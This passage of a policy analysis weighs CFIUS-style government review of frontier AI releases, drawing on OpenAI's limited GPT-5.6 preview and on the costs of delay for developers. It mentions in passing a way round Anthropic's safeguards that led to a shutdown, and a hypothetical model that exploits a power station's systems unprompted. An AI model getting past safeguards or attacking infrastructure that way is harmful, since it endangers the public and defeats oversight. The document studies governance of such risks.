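OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is the main first-hand account, because the government has refused to release its emails about trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. The government then asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI agreed to limit access to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", to keep testing and to coordinate closely with those partners before a wider release.

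The announcement didn't include the number of partners, a firm end date or any weakness that OpenAI had to fix first. According to The Stack, Bloomberg reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that some approved organisations could also use versions with weaker safeguards. The rollout therefore combined staged access with vetting of users.

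OpenAI described other protections as its own work. It had trained the models to refuse prohibited cyber requests, and separate programs checked answers as the models wrote them. If a program flagged possible misuse in a higher-risk case, it could pause the answer while a larger model read the conversation. OpenAI could also review a user's other conversations for a pattern of abuse. It planned to use the preview to test whether these safeguards blocked too much legitimate work, so the delay had some practical value for the company.

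It is less clear who decided which partners qualified. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, but the index of the withheld emails suggests that officials approved them. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration also approved the broad release that ended the restriction.

Nobody had a clear legal power to enforce the arrangement itself. If OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on the third day, it would not have broken any known agreement that carried a penalty. Executive Order 14409 created no licensing requirement, and De Mooy notes that the government had no statutory authority to force developers to hand over their models. Officials would have had to use some other power, such as the export controls they had imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. A law firm's article on Mondaq described the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of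 such controls.

OpenAI couldn't enforce the arrangement either. It had no published deadline to hold officials to and no safe harbour in return for cooperating. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

The case is good evidence that a large developer will accept a short restriction while officials have leverage over it, but weak evidence that informal conditions would survive a serious dispute, since OpenAI expected to release the models within weeks and had a strong interest in staying on good terms. De Mooy proposes a fixed set of review outcomes, including "proceed with conditions". Under that outcome, the developer would know what it had agreed to, and officials would have to explain what the condition was for.

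### When the next version arrives

CFIUS agreements generally have no end date, and their terms seldom change. In 2025 CFIUS materially modified four agreements and ended 23. This stability makes sense for foreign ownership. If a foreign company owns a radar manufacturer, the danger that it will copy the designs may be much the same five years later.

A condition on a model can become outdated in months. Suppose officials let a developer release a model if it adds a filter that blocks requests for code to attack power stations. The next version can operate a computer by itself, and it finds and exploits a flaw in a station's systems without anyone asking it for code. The filter still works as promised but no longer prevents the attack. The filter could also become unnecessary, if the next version reliably refuses such requests itself and the filter mainly obstructs engineers repairing power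 stations.

A CFIUS-style agreement would be checked every two years, and a developer that released a new version every three months would release eight versions between checks. Officials could negotiate new conditions for each version, but that would mean eight negotiations with one company in two years.

It may be better to attach the lasting conditions to the developer's security practices. The developer could promise to protect its weights from theft, test every new version before release, monitor misuse, report serious incidents within a fixed time, and tell officials before removing a safeguard or widening access. CFIUS agreements already regulate companies' conduct through security officers, access rules and audits, so they don't need a new clause for every product.

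Some developers already have practices that an agreement could make compulsory. OpenAI says it reproduces newly discovered jailbreaks, fixes them and adds them to its ongoing tests. An auditor could check whether it did this for each model, including models built after it signed the agreement.

However, a developer could follow every procedure and still produce a model with a dangerous ability that its tests missed. Conditions on the whole company would also last indefinitely and give officials influence over much more of its business, which is close to what the 2025 investment policy criticised.

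Officials could limit both problems by using two kinds of condition. A standing agreement, reviewed every two years, would cover the developer's security practice. Short-term conditions with a target date would address dangers specific to one model. GAO describes a precedent: the Department of Homeland Security amended an agreement with an expiry clause and renewed only the measures for risks that still concerned it.

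The short conditions should carry over to the next version until the developer has tested that version and shown officials that the conditions no longer fit. Otherwise a developer could escape a condition by making a small change and giving the model a new number.

Neither kind of condition can control what strangers do with published weights. A developer of an open-weight model can promise to test it thoroughly, repair it and share it first with a few defenders, but it has to do all of this before publication. If the model is still too dangerous after those steps, officials need the power to block its publication.

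## What the wait would cost an AI developer

Economists have measured how foreign investment review affects takeovers, share prices and start-up funding, but there is little evidence on the effect of the wait alone. The main studies compare industries or years that had more review with those that had less, so their results combine the effects of delay with those of refusals, conditions and legal costs.

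### What economists have measured

*Financial Protectionism, M&A Activity, and Shareholder Wealth* (Godsell, Lel and Miller, 2018) examines the law Congress passed after the Dubai Ports World dispute. It compares companies in industries that CFIUS had listed as critical to national security with companies in other industries, before and after 2007. After the law, the likelihood of a foreign takeover fell by 68 percent in the listed industries relative to the others. Domestic takeovers barely changed, so American buyers don't seem to have replaced the foreign ones.

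Companies in the listed industries also lost between 1.12 and 2.15 percent of their value relative to other companies over two or three days around five events in the law's passage and implementation. Their losses totaled $24.9 billion to $47.9 billion. The most likely takeover targets lost the most, which suggests that investors expected fewer bids. Miller explained in SMU's *National security law deters foreign investment* (2020) that foreign buyers usually pay in cash and offer higher premiums than American buyers. The journal version of the study, *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (2018), found that most of the fall in takeovers was among research-intensive companies.

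The 2007 law made a second stage of review more likely, but it also gave Congress a larger role and led to more conditions. The study can't separate these effects. The comparison group is imperfect because CFIUS can review a takeover in any industry. If foreign buyers became more cautious in every industry, the true effect was larger than 68 percent.

*National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* (Capkun and Grazioli, 2024) examines 23 bids for listed American companies that failed between 2008 and 2019 because of CFIUS. Presidents blocked three, and the companies withdrew the rest. Afterwards, investment by other companies in the same line of business fell by 20 percent, and companies that were already short of money cut back most. But 21 of the 23 buyers were Chinese, and the sample leaves out private companies. Because all the bids failed, the result is also weak evidence of how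 a 90-day wait affects a company that then gets clearance.

FIRRMA provided another test because it extended review to small venture capital stakes and affected some industries more than others. Paine compared the more and less affected industries in *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance*. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) report in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* that Chinese venture capital firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the more affected industries, relative to the others. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding in the more affected industries fell by 10 percent.

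That is more than the missing Chinese money can explain. Chinese investors had joined only about 10 percent of funding rounds, so losing 39 percent of those would have reduced the total by about 4 percent. American firms that used to invest alongside them also cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29 percent compared with their investment abroad. Paine measured innovation from the text of start-ups' websites and found that investors gave first-round funding to less innovative companies after FIRRMA.

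US-China relations were worsening at the same time, and the pandemic began as FIRRMA's main regulations took effect. Comparing industries controls for these events only if they affected both groups equally.

*Selective Scrutiny*, an undergraduate thesis using data from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases of American technology firms after FIRRMA, while companies from allied countries were largely unaffected. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that the fear of refusal deters more deals than the wait does, because allied buyers also had to wait for CFIUS.

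Much of the cost may also fall on companies that never file. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that CFIUS could review more than 10,000 deals a year, but it reviews 300 to 500. The companies in the other deals still have to work out whether to file, and Heifetz and Grotto think this probably costs more in total than the reviews. Some investors limit their stakes to less than 10 percent to avoid CFIUS review, which leaves start-ups with less money. An AI law would avoid most of this cost if it used a clear threshold that covered only a few large developers.

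Whether an AI review is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents as well as its cost to developers. Paine and colleagues describe an economic model in which restricting foreign corporate investment could be the best policy if the loss of technology did security damage equal to 2.3 percent of national output. In the model, fewer barriers are better if the damage is more modest. The harm prevented by an AI review is much harder to measure than lost sales.

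### Why a launch is different from a takeover

Companies that expect a CFIUS review can plan for it in their contract. A takeover agreement usually sets an "outside date", after which either side can walk away if the deal hasn't closed. The agreement may extend that date if only a government approval is missing. It may also require the buyer to pay a break fee if approval never comes. Ant Financial paid MoneyGram such a fee of $30 million, about 2.5 percent of its $1.2 billion offer.

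These terms don't remove the cost of delay. Godsell and colleagues point out that a long approval period gives rival bidders more time to appear. But the seller has a buyer that has promised to wait and has usually agreed on a price.

An AI developer has no such promise from its customers or rivals. Customers can switch to another model, and rivals have no reason to delay their own releases. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* explains that developers plan launches months ahead, around other products, customers' own projects and competitors' moves. A late change can disrupt all of these.

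Subscriptions reduce the loss for an established developer, because many customers who pay for access to its newest model will keep paying for the old one during a review. A start-up waiting to release its first model has no older model to sell. Trevor Horwitz, an executive at a cybersecurity compliance firm, told TechTarget that large AI companies could absorb a review more easily than small ones.

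### A calendar for Claude Fable 5

Suppose the government had accepted a notice for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released it, and the law had required the company to wait. The table applies the CFIUS rules for weekends and holidays.

| Date | Day | Stage of the imagined review | What happened in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 1 | Review begins | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
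| 12 June | 4 | | Anthropic shut off Fable 5 after the government's order |
| 26 June | 18 | | OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | 23 | | Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | 30 | A 30-day review ends | |
| 9 July | 31 | | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 23 July | 45 | The 45-day review ends | |
| 8 September | 92 | The investigation ends, because day 90 is the Sunday before Labor Day | |
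| 23 September | 107 | The President's time ends | |
| 8 October | 122 | The President's time ends if the Treasury extended the investigation | |

A 30-day review would have let Anthropic release Fable 5 at about the same time as GPT-5.6. Under the full CFIUS timetable, GPT-5.6 would have been on sale for 76 days before the President had to decide on Fable 5. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so customers would also have had a Chinese alternative.

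If OpenAI had also had to wait, and officials had accepted its notice on 26 June, the investigation of GPT-5.6 would have ended on 24 September, 16 days after the one for Fable 5. Both companies would have lost months of sales, but neither would have gained much advantage over the other. Their competitive losses would have been mainly to Moonshot and other developers not covered by the law.

Releasing at once didn't give Anthropic uninterrupted sales, either. Because of the 19-day shutdown, a 30-day review would have reduced public access by only about 11 days compared with what happened. That estimate relies on hindsight and holds only if the review would have prevented the shutdown. If reviewers had missed Amazon's way around the safeguards, the shutdown order might have come later.

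### How much of a lead a review could use up

A developer earns the most from a new model during its lead, while customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. If rivals don't have to wait, the share of the lead lost to a review is roughly the wait divided by the length of the lead. The table shows this share for four possible leads, counted from the day the model is ready.

| Time until a rival catches up | 30-day wait | 105-day wait | 120-day wait |
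|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 50% | All of it | All of it |
| 120 days | 25% | 88% | All of it |
| 240 days | 13% | 44% | 50% |
| 365 days | 8% | 29% | 33% |

Fable 5 became public 30 days before GPT-5.6. Even a 30-day review would have erased that lead for customers who found the two models equally good. Customers who needed something only Fable 5 could do would have waited longer, so the same delay would have cost Anthropic less with them.

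If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears 60 days after an American model is ready, the last 45 days of a 105-day hold on the American model do little to protect the public.

These percentages overstate the loss in one way, because a model can still earn money after rivals catch up. A regular delay also doesn't have to reduce how often a developer releases models. A company that finishes a new model every 91 days could still release one every 91 days, each 105 days late, if officials can review two models at once.

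If officials can review only one of that company's models at a time, a queue forms. The first model waits 105 days. The second is ready on day 91 but can't enter review until day 105, so it waits 119 days. The third waits 133 days and the fourth 147. The number of reviewers can therefore matter as much as the legal deadline.

### Why the added delay could be much shorter

Developers already test their models before release, and the government could review them during the same weeks. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic finishes training Fable 5 on 1 May and needs until 9 June for its own tests. If officials accept a notice on 11 May, a 30-day review ends on 9 June and adds no delay. The full CFIUS timetable would run to 25 August, adding 77 days.

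The overlap works only if reviewers can test something close to the final model. If the developer changes the safeguards in the last week, reviewers have to repeat some tests or accept results from a version that won't be released. A law could let reviewers test the model's abilities early and its safeguards last, since abilities usually take longer to examine and a new filter doesn't require retraining the whole model.

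Some developers already choose to delay public access. TechTarget reports that on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. The company was holding back a wider release until it had stronger safeguards. It would have lost few public sales to a government review during that period, since it wasn't offering the model to the public.

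The wait also gives software makers time to fix flaws, although each extra day probably helps less because they fix the easiest and most urgent ones first. Some of their customers, such as hospitals, install updates slowly, which is the best argument for allowing more than 30 days.

Business customers may accept a short delay. Tyler Saltsman, who runs an AI cybersecurity company, told TechTarget that a brief review is often worth it if the product becomes more secure. George Ng, the technology chief of a content moderation company, expected a delay to have little effect on everyday work such as reviewing documents, because existing models do it well. He thought cybersecurity and defence users might be more sensitive to delay.

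Some of the people a complete hold is meant to help would therefore be among those it hurts most. Officials could avoid this by letting trusted defenders use the model during the review, as the executive order allows once the government's early access period ends. The developer would then lose sales to the general public, but the model would not go entirely unused.

### What would settle the argument

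CFIUS could measure the cost of waiting with records it already has. The funding lapses of 2025 and 2026 stopped its deadlines for reasons unrelated to any particular deal. Researchers could compare low-risk deals that CFIUS accepted a few weeks before a lapse with similar deals that cleared before the lapse began. If the delayed companies abandoned more deals, paid more for loans or renegotiated their prices, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the extra weeks cost. The companies' filings are confidential, so CFIUS would have to do the study itself or publish anonymized results.

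For AI, the government could ask each developer to record its planned release date before a review starts, so that the company couldn't later claim it had been ready sooner. Officials would then record when the review ended, when the model came out, and which repairs defenders made in between.

If most reviews ended before the developer's own tests did, a review law would cost developers little. If finished models regularly sat unused while customers moved to rivals, Congress would have good reason to shorten the review or fund more testers. The repair records would show whether defenders were still fixing serious flaws on day 60 or had finished by day 20. The government could begin collecting this data under the voluntary framework, without waiting for a new law.

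### CFIUS's attempt to shorten its own waits

In May 2025 the Treasury responded to complaints about delay by announcing the Known Investor Program, which would let CFIUS study foreign investors before they propose a particular deal. The Treasury tested the programme with investors that file often. In September 2026 the programme was still a pilot, and an official expected it to start in early 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). It would not formally change the CFIUS timetable, so any time saved would come from officials finishing before their deadlines.

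Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) sets out the program's proposed entry rules. An investor must have filed at least three deals in the past three years and expect to file another within a year. Investors with past compliance problems or certain links to China and other adversary countries can't join. Applicants must describe their ownership and management, the investors in their funds, and the partners they often invest with.

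Members would still have to file when the law requires it, and CFIUS would still judge each deal separately. Membership would probably help mainly by lowering the chance of a second-stage investigation. A member could also tell sellers that CFIUS already knew it, which might help it compete with American bidders that don't need clearance.

The application may be a lot of work for that benefit. The pilot questionnaire asked for more than CFIUS requires from an investor in a normal filing, according to Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program*. In February, the law firm Sidley doubted that the benefits clearly justified the burden, but it expected the details to become clearer (*US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast-Track CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

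The programme may also be most helpful to investors who wait the least, because CFIUS probably already clears frequent investors from friendly countries in the first stage. It would not help a first-time investor with a complicated deal.

### Vetting a developer before it has a model to release

CFIUS can learn much of what it needs to know about an investor in advance, because the threat in its risk test comes from the buyer. If a pension fund buys an American port in January and an American software company in March, its owners and foreign ties may barely change between the two deals. For the second deal, CFIUS then has to study only the software company and what the fund could do with it.

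Most of the risk in an AI release comes from the new model and the people who might misuse it. A developer with an excellent record can unintentionally train a model that is much better than its last one at designing pathogens. Officials who know the company well would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

Vetting could still remove some of the work from the review. Before the review begins, officials could check the developer's security practices, agree on secure equipment for the tests and clear the engineers who would help run them. If those tasks would otherwise take 12 days of a 30-day review, a vetted developer might get an answer in 18 days with the same amount of testing.

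Officials might come to trust a vetted developer's name and test its models less carefully. To prevent that, a law could let vetted developers skip only the checks on the company itself and require the same capability tests for everyone.

An AI programme should admit any developer that passes the security checks, and should offer those checks while the model is still in training. It should not copy the rule requiring three filings in three years. A start-up with its first frontier model couldn't meet that rule, so it would wait longest despite being least able to bear the delay.
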